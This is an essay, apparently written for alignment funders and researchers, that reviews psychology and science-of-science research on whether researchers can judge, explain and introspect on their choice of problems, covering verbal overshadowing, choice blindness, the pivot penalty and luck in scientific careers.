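An alignment researcher gets frequent feedback from her experiments but may get none on her choice of problem. She will suffer along with everyone else if advanced AI goes badly, but her salary and reputation depend on what her colleagues think of the work now, and she may never be able to trace a bad outcome back to her own choice. The conditions that make it sensible to trust experienced judgment are therefore mostly missing. Twenty years of choosing problems without feedback could make her very confident without making her any better at it.

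Administrators can't take much comfort from this. The German foresters also waited decades to see a second crop, and after the first they were convinced that their tables were right. A funder who scores alignment projects by papers or benchmark results could make the same mistake. Researchers can also make it without pressure from a funder, as Nanda's team did with its scores for sparse autoencoders.

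### Reasons, forms and readers

Scott repeats a story that circulated in medical training, about a physician at the turn of the twentieth century who was unusually good at spotting early syphilis. Laboratory tests confirmed his diagnoses, but he couldn't say what he was seeing. Hospital administrators asked two other doctors to watch him examine patients for several weeks. Eventually the three of them realised that he was picking up a slight tremor in the patients' eyes, and other doctors could then look for it too. The story may be embellished, but in it a demand for reasons spread a skill without destroying it. The administrators used trained observers and gave them time. The physician presumably couldn't have explained his diagnoses on a written form.

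Some losses can occur no matter how an organisation asks for reasons. Writing takes time, and a rival may read the result. People at several of the laboratories Collins visited worried that larger organisations would take over every promising use of the laser. Having to explain a judgment might also make it worse, a possibility psychologists have tested in the laboratory. Even excellent written reasons can't replace the apprenticeship that Polanyi described.

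Fixed forms create a further problem by pushing every project towards the same shape. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) recounts that Collins found the laser builders he studied by wandering around the laboratories at the University of Essex in search of a thesis topic. He would have struggled to describe that search under "objectives and milestones", but on a blank page he could have written that he wanted to spend a month watching physicists because he suspected that they learned things nobody wrote down.

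Frequent reporting takes far more time than writing down reasons once. In a two-year project of about 450 working days, a researcher who spends one day at the start writing down her reasons uses 0.2 percent of the time. If she also spends two days a month on progress reports, they take 48 days, or nearly 11 percent. She may also be less willing to change direction, since she has to explain each change. Funders can avoid much of this by giving long grants to individuals.

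The hardest problem to fix is a manager who doesn't understand the work. She can't tell a good reason from a fluent one, so she will tend to judge what she can see, such as whether the researcher met milestones. Kelly could have read the same written justification and asked about the one assumption that mattered. But he had also seen many projects succeed or fail in the telephone network, and even an expert manager in alignment has no comparable experience. That manager has less reason than Kelly did to rely on her instincts, and like the researcher, she should write down her reasons when she turns a project down.

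## Whether explaining a judgment makes it worse

Paperwork takes time from research, but a defender of taste can make the stronger claim that a researcher who explains why she likes a project will judge it less well than if she had simply chosen. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since about 1990, mostly on students judging food, pictures and faces.

### Jam and university courses

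Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of expert tasters. Some students just tasted and rated the jams, while others wrote down the reasons for their preferences before rating them. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, citing a popular book, reports a correlation of 0.55 between the ratings of the experts and the students who just tasted, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ratings of the students who wrote reasons agreed little with the experts' ratings, but closely matched the opinions implied by their written reasons.

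In a larger experiment, 243 students chose university courses, and the researchers compared their choices with other students' evaluations of the courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups chose less well by this standard than students who did neither. Rating every feature seems to have made the students' opinions more moderate, so they distinguished less between good and bad courses. Grant panels that use scoring forms rate proposals in a similar way and may have the same problem.

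But someone who disagrees with experts about jam hasn't obviously made a mistake. Wilson raised this objection himself, and his next study measured whether people were happy with what they chose.

### Posters

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia a Monet poster, a Van Gogh poster and three humorous posters, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The rest wrote about their degree and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, picked one to take home.

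Of the 21 students who had written about their careers, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had written reasons. An experimenter phoned them an average of 25 days later to ask whether they had hung the poster, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The students who had written reasons were less satisfied, scoring −0.26 against 0.26 for the others on a scale where 0 was about average.

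Wilson and colleagues think the students found it easier to say something nice about a cartoon than about a Monet. On average, the students gave 1.95 reasons for liking a humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, and their ratings closely followed their reasons (the average correlation was 0.93). A few weeks later, the reasons had presumably faded and the students' usual taste had returned, but they still had the humorous poster.

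This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the data. If it were right, students who wrote reasons and still took a Monet or Van Gogh would have been as happy as everyone else, but they scored −0.10, against 0.23 for students who took one without writing reasons. These groups are small and the students sorted themselves into them, so the difference may mean little. Or perhaps writing reasons also makes people notice flaws in whatever they choose.

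### Describing a bank robber

Jonathan Schooler, who worked on the jam study, had already found a similar effect in memory. In 1990 he and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing. The usual explanation, summarised in *Skimming the Surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004), is that describing a face draws attention to separate features, such as the nose, and away from the relations between them, which are harder to put into words but matter more for recognition.

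Later studies tended to find smaller effects, and some found none, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories with a plan fixed in advance. In the original protocol, people did a puzzle for 20 minutes after the video, described the robber and went straight to the lineup. The replication protocol mistakenly put the description immediately after the video, before the puzzle. Nobody noticed until the work was under way, and most of the laboratories then ran the correct order as well.

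| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Drop in correct identifications (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute puzzle, lineup | 31 | 4 points (0.9 to 7.2) |
| Video, 20-minute puzzle, description, lineup | 22 | 16 points (12.1 to 20.5) |

Verbal overshadowing is real, and its size depends heavily on timing. Alogna and colleagues can't say which delay matters, because swapping the tasks changed both the time from video to description and the time from description to lineup. Among people who got the lineup wrong, those who had described the robber were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to accuse an innocent man. Describing him may therefore have made people more cautious, whether or not it also damaged their memory.

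*Turning the Lens* (Schooler, 2014) notes that one of Schooler's own small experiments, with timing close to the accidental version, had shown a drop of 22 points, while the replication's 31 laboratories found a drop of 4. The jam and poster studies, with 49 and 43 students, could easily have exaggerated their effects just as badly.

### Insight problems

Solving a puzzle is somewhat more like research than recognising a face is, especially if the puzzle is an insight problem, where the obvious approach fails and the answer tends to arrive suddenly. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) interrupted students after two minutes on such problems. Those who had to write down how they had been trying to solve them got 36% right, and those who did a crossword instead got 46%. Repeating the experiment gave 37% and 47%, with 51% for students who weren't interrupted. In two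 further experiments, students said their thoughts aloud as they worked. This made them worse at insight problems (by 35 percentage points in one comparison) but made almost no difference to problems they could solve step by step.

Researchers have argued about this result ever since. Fleck and Weisberg found no harm from thinking aloud. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, tested 80 people and found that talking hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but whether a problem needed insight made no clear difference. Schooler himself says he got the insight effect more easily at first than later. But Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed the earlier experiments with a method that can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, and concluded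 that some studies had been wrong to report no effect.

In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) gave 120 students one problem each. Students given the insight problem had to move one line in a drawing of a deer so that the deer looked in another direction. Those given the non-insight problem had to replace letters with numbers to make a sum correct.

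| | Silent | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| Deer problem | 57% solved it | 13% |
| Letters and numbers | 30% | 80% |

These effects are very large and go in opposite directions, but they come from only one problem of each kind. The deer problem is also spatial, so Gilhooly's account could explain the result too. A student thesis, Nkenguruke (2026), *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, found that neither thinking aloud nor explaining changed how many problems people solved, but with 28 participants it could have missed a real effect.

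Talking probably interferes with solving some problems whose solution is hard to put into words, but it can help a lot with problems that people solve in steps. Choosing a research project involves both kinds of problem. The idea for a project may arrive like the solution to the deer problem, so asking a researcher to narrate her thoughts while she waits for it seems unwise. Comparing five finished proposals is more like the arithmetic, so talking may help with that.

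### Explaining to other people

Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies to find out whether asking people to think aloud in experiments changes their thinking. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), a review that summarises their results, people who only said what was already on their minds performed about the same as people who stayed silent. People who also had to explain their thinking did better on average. Ericsson (2002) had already pointed out that verbal overshadowing experiments differ from free thinking aloud because they prescribe what people must say. That distinction explains why someone describing a face might behave differently from someone thinking aloud while solving a puzzle. It doesn't explain why the students in the 1993 insight experiments did worse, since they were free to say whatever came to mind.

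The average from 94 studies is evidence against the general claim that explaining a judgment makes it worse. It doesn't rule out harm in particular cases, and according to the review, the effect may depend on the task. A defender of taste can still argue that choosing a problem is an exception, but would need some evidence for this.

A request for a theory of impact also differs from the poster study because somebody will read the answer. Wilson and colleagues told the students that they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter dropped the pages in a bin, so nobody could question them by asking, for example, whether a funny caption would still be funny in a month. Tetlock and Kim tested the effect of an audience in 1987 by asking people to predict other people's personalities. Schooler and colleagues report that those who believed they would be publicly accountable for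 their decisions thought in more complex ways and made more accurate predictions.

Lerner and Tetlock, who reviewed this research, found that the effects of accountability also depend on whether people are accountable for how they decide or for the results. This would matter in alignment because a researcher who expects her funder to judge her by results has a motive to pick a problem that will produce some within the grant. If she instead expects questions about how she compared the options, her best preparation is to compare them properly.

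### What is easy to say

People judge most things by combining many considerations without noticing how much weight each gets. The experiments that do find harm suggest that when people have to give reasons, they think of considerations that are easy to say and sound sensible, and then give these too much weight. Wilson and colleagues imagine someone who likes a Monet. Asked to explain her reaction, she finds it easiest to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject, so she decides she doesn't like the painting much.

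The same thing could happen with research proposals. Suppose a researcher is comparing two projects. She usually gives 70% of the weight to how ripe the problem is, which she finds hard to explain, and 30% to how clear the milestones are, but when she writes out her reasons, she reverses the weights. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| | Ripeness | Milestones | Usual weights | After writing reasons |
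|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Project B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

She has learned nothing new about either project, but she now prefers B. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether her usual weights were good. The interpretation of the jam and poster experiments more or less depends on people's usual weights being good, which is a reasonable assumption for people who have eaten jam all their lives. If she had been overrating ripeness, writing down her reasons would have corrected the error.

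On this account, explaining a judgment should do the most harm when the judgment is good but the person has few words for it. People used to talking about the subject do seem to be less affected. In the poster study, writing reasons lowered later satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54 among students who had taken few art courses, but only from 0.14 to −0.02 among those who had taken more. The sample was too small to establish this difference firmly. Similarly, in an earlier study of political opinions, knowledgeable people gave reasons that agreed with one another and kept their opinions, while less knowledgeable people changed theirs. The effect also depends on what people are judging. In the original work on verbal overshadowing, describing faces and colours impaired memory for them, but describing a spoken statement if anything slightly helped memory for it.

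The timing results suggest that deciding straight after giving reasons carries a further risk. The effect on the lineup was largest when people went to it right after writing their description, and the students chose their posters minutes after writing about them.

### From jam to research projects

Given these findings, an experienced alignment researcher is less protected from the effects of being questioned than she might hope. She has a large technical vocabulary, and the proposals she compares are already in words. She also has weeks to choose, so an opinion that changed while she was writing has time to change back before she commits. Spending more time on the reasons themselves may not help, since Wilson and colleagues mention another study in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

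A newcomer resembles the students more closely, because she has few words for what she notices and probably holds views that don't fit together. Being asked for reasons is therefore more likely to change her judgment. But she also has less good judgment to lose, because she has had hardly any practice at knowing which problems matter, while the students had years of practice at knowing what they liked.

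The laboratory evidence should worry funders most when they are dealing with someone who has long practice, frequent feedback and little habit of explaining herself, such as an engineer who can tell that a training run is about to fail. Her skill is tactical taste. Judgment about which problem to choose gets so little feedback that we can't tell from the experiments whether it is good enough for explanation to spoil. The experiments also give little guidance on what would count as spoiling it. The only standard that matters for a student's choice of poster is whether she likes it, but a researcher can love a project that does nothing to make AI safer.

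An easy precaution for a researcher worried about this effect is to rate the projects before writing anything, write her reasons, wait a few days and rate the projects again. If the ratings agree, the writing has done no harm. If they differ, she still has her first judgment, and she can ask a colleague whether the change came from a consideration she had missed or from one that was merely easy to write down. None of these experiments tested this procedure.

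## Whether researchers know why they choose their problems

A researcher's explanation of a choice may be false even if giving it doesn't harm her judgment. Someone confabulates when she sincerely gives a reason that did not cause her choice. If researchers often do this, their colleagues can't learn much about how they choose by asking them. The researchers may also be wrong about their own reasons, which is a problem because they rely on their sense of why a project attracts them.

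### Stockings, detergent and a disagreeable teacher

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, the two psychologists asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

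In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, word pairs like this raised the frequency of the intended answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

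In the experiment closest to research taste, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, and half saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who disliked him said that his accent and mannerisms had caused their dislike, when in fact their dislike had made them find those traits irritating. A newcomer to alignment could make the same mistake if she admired the people in a subfield, came to find its problems deep as a result, and later said that she had joined those people because of the problems.

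Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked why they made a choice, they usually answer by considering what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. These answers are correct only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If so, researchers will tend to say they chose a problem because it is important, whether or not that is true, since hardly any reason for choosing a research problem is more plausible.

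The two psychologists admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments don't show people could never be accurate.

### Objections to the stockings experiment

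Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that position caused shoppers to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings. People tend to look at a row of items one at a time from left to right. If a shopper's rule is to prefer each new pair unless it is worse than the last, she ends up with the one on the right, and she is correct to say that she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

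They also distinguish the belief that triggers a decision from whatever produced that belief years earlier. Someone orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, and she thinks so because her mother told her, when she was a child, that it contains iron. She may have forgotten the conversation, but she still knows why she ordered the spinach. A researcher may likewise have forgotten that her supervisor first persuaded her that models might hide their goals. If she works on detectors because she believes this, and says so, her explanation is true but incomplete.

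In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks, a philosopher adds that the stocking experiment practically invites confabulation, because no pair was better than any other and any reason a shopper gave for preferring one had to be wrong. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in the dark. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics who rely on the experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to access.

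In *Verbal Reports as Data*, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argue that people can report what they were paying attention to if someone asks them immediately about that particular occasion. They object that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked too late, or asked people why they had behaved differently from another group. People couldn't answer the second kind of question from memory, because each person had been in only one group.

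The students were probably wrong about the teacher because they had nothing to compare their reactions with. A student who had seen only the cold version couldn't know how she would have reacted to the warm one, but she answered confidently. A researcher is in much the same position. She has had only one career, so she can't know which problems would have excited her if she had trained in a different laboratory.

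### Switched photographs

Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group of people had been influenced by something they didn't mention. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

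People noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. Counting what they said afterwards raised this to 26% at most. They were no better at catching switches between faces that looked quite different. When they explained a choice they hadn't made, they were as confident, detailed and emotional as when they explained a real one, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

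The same group then tried the trick on opinions people might care about more. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden slip of paper then came away from the questionnaire, reversing two of the statements before people read them aloud and discussed them. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

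People with more extreme views on a statement were more likely to notice that it had been reversed, but even those who had chosen the very end of the scale missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. A researcher's certainty that she has strong views about which problems matter may therefore not mean that she would notice if those views were reversed.

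In a later Swedish study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers to a political survey, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. But detection rates vary a lot with the method. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another. One possible reason is that the first experiment used a magic trick to alter a paper survey, and people don't expect answers on paper to change. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the faces experiment on computers with 32 people in Singapore. Participants caught 17% of the switches as they happened, but by the end three quarters of them had reported noticing something wrong.

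### Noticing and saying nothing

That gap suggests some people notice the switch and don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring people's pupils, which widen when they are surprised. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. Eight times, the computer showed them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the trick and asked which pictures had been switched. A second experiment did the same with 23 people and black-and-white faces.

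| Experiment | Switches people reported at the time |
|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 13% |
| Singapore, faces on a computer | 17% |
| Hall and colleagues, moral statements on paper | 41% |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues, black-and-white faces | 60% |

In the experiment with colour photographs, people later identified 84% of the switches, with few false alarms. The ten people who had never objected identified as many as everyone else, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened on switched trials that they didn't report.

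This suggests that people miss the switch much less often than the term "choice blindness" implies, at least for photographs they had five seconds to study. The result is weaker for faces, where people neither reported nor later identified about a quarter of the switches. It also doesn't show how many people in the original card experiment noticed the switch but didn't say so.

Eight of the ten people who had stayed silent said that they had given reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. They were being insincere, so this wasn't confabulation. They gave a reason because someone in charge asked for one, as grant applicants may also do. A funder who reads a fluent case for a project can't tell whether the stated reason was the applicant's real one, whether she mistakenly believes it was, or whether she gave it only because she thinks the form requires one.

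### When people can report their reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives much better evidence that people can know their reasons. In the first of several experiments, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person then said how much weight they had given each feature. Morris and colleagues calculated the weights that best explained each person's choices and compared them with the weights that person had reported.

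The average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights behind their choices was 0.80. It was 0.86 in a repeat of the experiment with a different set of homes for each person, and 0.57 for choices between real films. About half the people in the housing experiments used only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving out such people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

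To test whether people had achieved this by noticing what they had picked, without introspection, Morris and colleagues showed other people the same choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These observers did distinctly worse than the people who had made the choices. The result would have surprised most specialists. A sample of 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the housing experiments, and senior faculty were the furthest off.

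So a researcher who compares several written proposals can probably say roughly how much she cared about cost or clear milestones. But the experiment made this easy, because people knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the nine features were in front of them. Morris and colleagues didn't test whether someone who has admired her supervisor for years could tell how much this affects her view of a proposal. Accuracy also varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were not reliably more accurate. A researcher's reputation for being thoughtful about her own motives may therefore be weak evidence that she knows them.

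A skilled interviewer may improve people's reports. *A first person access* describes a version of the faces experiment in which people missed about 80% of the switches, but detected 80% when an expert guided them in describing their choice. This fits the story of the physician who could spot syphilis, whose colleagues eventually worked out what he was seeing. A researcher who can't explain her preference on a form might do better if someone spent an hour asking her what she had noticed about each proposal.

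People seem to know their own reasons least well when they had little basis for a choice. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports that when the internal evidence for a decision is weak, people confabulate about it with high confidence. A choice between two lines of alignment research can easily be like this, because nobody has much evidence about which will matter. A researcher may therefore choose on little evidence and later feel that she had excellent reasons.

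### Reasons made for other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, which may explain why people are poor at reporting the causes of their choices. Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo make the related proposal, in a comment on Newell and Shanks, that conscious thinking is partly "for talking".

Mercier and Sperber also think that people are lazy and biased when they produce arguments for their own side, but fairly demanding when they judge someone else's. Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and two of the choice-blindness researchers, Johansson and Hall. People gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then judged what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was really their own. Many who didn't recognize their own argument rejected it, and they did so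 more often when their answer had been wrong.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, a researcher's theory of impact is better treated as a first argument for others to challenge than as a report of her real motives, and most of the benefit comes from the challenge. A researcher who writes two pages that nobody reads has done only the part of reasoning that people do badly, which is arguing for their own views. Mercier and Sperber's theory also explains why someone can make a poor case for her own project and still find the flaw in a colleague's.

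The theory predicts good results when people disagree but all want to get the answer right. The best argument won't necessarily win, because people who share a wish tend to give one another reasons for it.

### Hunches have causes too

A defender of taste might use the evidence on confabulation to argue against asking researchers for reasons. If researchers invent many of their reasons after choosing a problem, there seems little point in demanding them, and it would be more honest to let people follow their hunches.

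But a researcher who feels that a problem is important, and says she can't explain why, can still be wrong about where the feeling comes from. She is claiming that it comes from something about the problem that makes it important, and not from her supervisor's reputation or the pleasure of the mathematics. This is a claim about what caused her own state of mind, like the students' claims about the teacher's accent.

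Confabulation may be a bigger problem for hunches than for arguments. Suppose the detector researcher chose her project because her best friend worked on detectors, and she thought of her theory of impact a week later. A critic can still ask whether detectors that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones, and the answer doesn't depend on why she chose the project. But a critic can judge an unexplained hunch only by its source. We could trust her hunch if her earlier ones had usually been right, even without knowing how she formed them, but hardly anyone has such a record in choosing alignment problems.

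The real cause of a researcher's choice of problem matters if a critic hopes to change her mind. If she never relied on the argument she gives for it, she can concede the argument and continue the project, and a clever researcher will soon find another argument. So a funder should ask her in advance what result would make her stop, and find out whether she has ever stopped a project for such a reason. This would be more informative than asking again how strongly she believes in the project.

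### Old chemicals and familiar genes

Another way to learn how scientists choose is to look at what they have worked on. The sociologists Jacob Foster and James Evans and the biologist Andrey Rzhetsky did this for biomedicine in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in a journal in 2015). They built a network of the chemicals that appeared in millions of abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research. A new paper might add a chemical to the network, connect two known chemicals for the first time, or return to an existing connection.

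They found that scientists mostly return to what is known, that risky strategies are rare, and that the mix of strategies has been very stable over time. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but they estimated that the extra reward didn't make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. Invented numbers show how this can happen.

| Project | Chance of a publishable result | Citations if published | Expected citations |
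|---|---|---|---|
| Known connection | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| New connection | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |

A scientist who needs to publish steadily should choose the known connection, although the new one would make the better paper. Someone who wants a major prize might gamble on the new one. After studying prizewinners, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans concluded that such gambles explain much of the risky work scientists do. The database contains only published papers, so they had to infer how often risky projects fail, which makes this part of the result less certain than the finding that scientists mostly stay with known connections.

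Few biologists would say they chose a chemical because thousands of people had already published on it, and they may never have made that calculation. A scientist who has spent ten years in a system that rewards safe projects could come to feel that safe projects are the promising ones. Her taste would be real, even though it would reflect her career incentives fairly closely.

Genes provide an even clearer example, since there is a complete list of what biologists could have studied. They have concentrated on a minority of known genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) accurately predicted the number of papers on each human gene, the year of the first report, and how much money the US National Institutes of Health had spent on it. They used a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties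 of the genes, along with what scientists knew about related genes in laboratory organisms such as mice.

The properties that predicted how much attention a gene received were largely those that had made it easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Favoring such genes was sensible at the time, because there was little point in choosing a gene that nobody could work with, but it makes less sense to keep the same priorities after the methods have improved. An outsider could predict much about biologists' choices without asking anyone which genes mattered for health. Importance may still have played some part, and the finding doesn't show that biologists chose badly in each case.

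Biologists can now test thousands of genes at once, and neglected genes are frequent hits in these experiments. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays* found that the shift towards familiar genes happens when scientists summarise and write up their results, and that later studies don't reverse it. Across many papers, the genes that scientists single out tend to be those that people have already written about, although a biologist may feel that she is simply picking the interesting ones from a long list.

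Choosing to study a familiar gene is also easier to justify, because there are already papers to cite, and this is a problem for people who want researchers to write down their reasons.

### The cost of changing direction

A scientist may keep working on her current topic even when she knows another is more important. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how reluctant scientists are to change topics. He looked at money the NIH had set aside for research on particular topics, and examined how the distance between a topic and scientists' earlier work related to who applied. He found that it took a substantial amount of expected funding to get a scientist to change topics even slightly.

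This may undermine the claim that scientists choose problems by importance, since a public agency said a topic mattered, offered to fund it, and still had trouble attracting people from nearby fields. But the scientists may have disagreed that the topic mattered, or known that they would do the new work badly. Polanyi thought scientists should pick problems suited to their abilities, so he would have seen nothing wrong with their behaviour. Myers also found signs that targeted funding attracted more productive scientists, which might make up for its extra cost.

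Ryan Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further people move from their previous work, the less likely their new work is to have a high impact. They studied millions of papers and patents, measuring how far each was from the same person's earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals cited with those the author had cited before. They found this "pivot penalty" in nearly every field, and it has grown over the past five decades.

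Researchers who change fields may differ from those who don't. For example, their old work may have been going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers out of their usual areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found the penalty.

So a researcher who sticks to what she knows may be making a good decision for reasons she has never spelled out. But the penalty for changing topics is an average, and it is measured in citations. Someone who leaves a crowded part of machine learning for a neglected alignment problem might publish a less influential paper and do more good. During the pandemic, some of the researchers who switched to studying the virus presumably expected their papers to be worse than usual, and were right to switch anyway.

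### What alignment researchers say about their own choices

Alignment researchers who have described their choices candidly often mention the same influences that appear in these studies. In accounts that were not part of a grant application, Segerie said he wanted to reuse his training, Nanda mentioned the appeal of the puzzles, and Perez gave some of the credit to his colleagues.

Researchers defending a project tend to talk about its importance. Nanda's 19 arguments for interpretability were about reducing the risk from AI. He has also said that the work is fun, but that wasn't one of the 19. Mercier and Sperber would expect people to choose reasons that suit the listener. Both accounts can be true, because someone can pick a problem for its importance, stay for the fun and be good at it because of her training. But a written case is likely to leave out some of what motivated her, and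 a relaxed interview may be a better way to find out.

These are a few prominent people's recollections, and they may not be typical. Segerie also made his remark in a post criticising interpretability, where saying that he had drifted into the subject helped his argument. To find out how well alignment researchers know their own reasons, someone would have to compare the reasons they give with the problems they choose.

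Morris and colleagues' method would work well for testing whether researchers know why they choose their problems. An experimenter could write 100 pairs of short project descriptions that vary in how likely the work is to succeed, how much it would reduce risk, how close it is to the researcher's background, and whether somebody famous already works on it. The researchers would choose one project from each pair and then say how much each feature had influenced their choices. Most would probably say that the famous name had no influence, and the experimenter could check this against their 100 choices.

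## What the careers of celebrated scientists can show

A defender of taste may not mind that researchers misreport their reasons, so long as their choices turn out well. Some scientists make one important discovery after another, and people naturally credit them with a gift for choosing problems. Hamming used this repetition to argue that great science is not just luck. He pointed to Einstein, who did many different good things, and asked, "Wasn't it a little too repetitive?" He also cited Claude Shannon, who had done other good work several years before founding information theory. Hamming concluded that luck determines which important thing a scientist does, but not whether she does one.

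Luck alone would produce some repetition, however, and Hamming didn't estimate how much.

### How often luck repeats

Suppose 10,000 researchers are equally able. Each tries 10 projects, and each project has a 2% chance of a breakthrough, whatever happens on the others. The chance that a researcher has exactly k breakthroughs is the number of ways to pick k projects out of 10, times 0.02ᵏ, times 0.98¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

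| Breakthroughs | Calculation | Chance | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98¹⁰ | 0.8171 | 8,171 |
| 1 | 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ | 0.1667 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 45 × 0.02² × 0.98⁸ | 0.0153 | 153 |
| 3 or more | 1 minus the chances above | 0.0009 | 9 |

About nine people will have three or more breakthroughs without being any better than the rest. Students will presumably ask them how they choose their problems.

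The answer depends heavily on the invented numbers. If each researcher tries 20 projects, 71 researchers will have three or more breakthroughs. Prolific scientists tend to stay prolific, so some of them may succeed repeatedly just because they try more often. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) followed 320,564 scientists with long careers and found that half of the most productive remained among the most productive.

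Hamming is probably still right that luck alone doesn't explain Einstein's success. If each project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a breakthrough on the scale of relativity, only about one researcher in 8 million would make three such breakthroughs in ten projects. But Hamming's argument is much weaker for scientists who are merely very successful, and most people with a reputation for taste are in that group.

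Separating skill from luck requires knowing how many people tried, how many projects each tried, and how often projects like theirs succeed. Knowing what the successful people did next would help even more. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 researchers are unusually able and have a 20% chance of a breakthrough on each project. About 41 people will then have three or more breakthroughs, of whom 32 are able and 9 are lucky. This group will succeed on about 16% of their next projects, compared with 2% if everyone is equally able.

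Even then, the cause might not be skill, because one success can help bring about the next. Hamming thought so little of his Bell Labs colleague Clogston that he would have fired him, but John Pierce, who ran the group, kept him. Clogston then invented the Clogston cable and went on to have a steady stream of good ideas, which Hamming attributed to Clogston's new confidence. The story also suggests that taste is hard to judge, since Hamming misjudged Clogston despite having spent years studying what makes scientists great.

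### Missing failures

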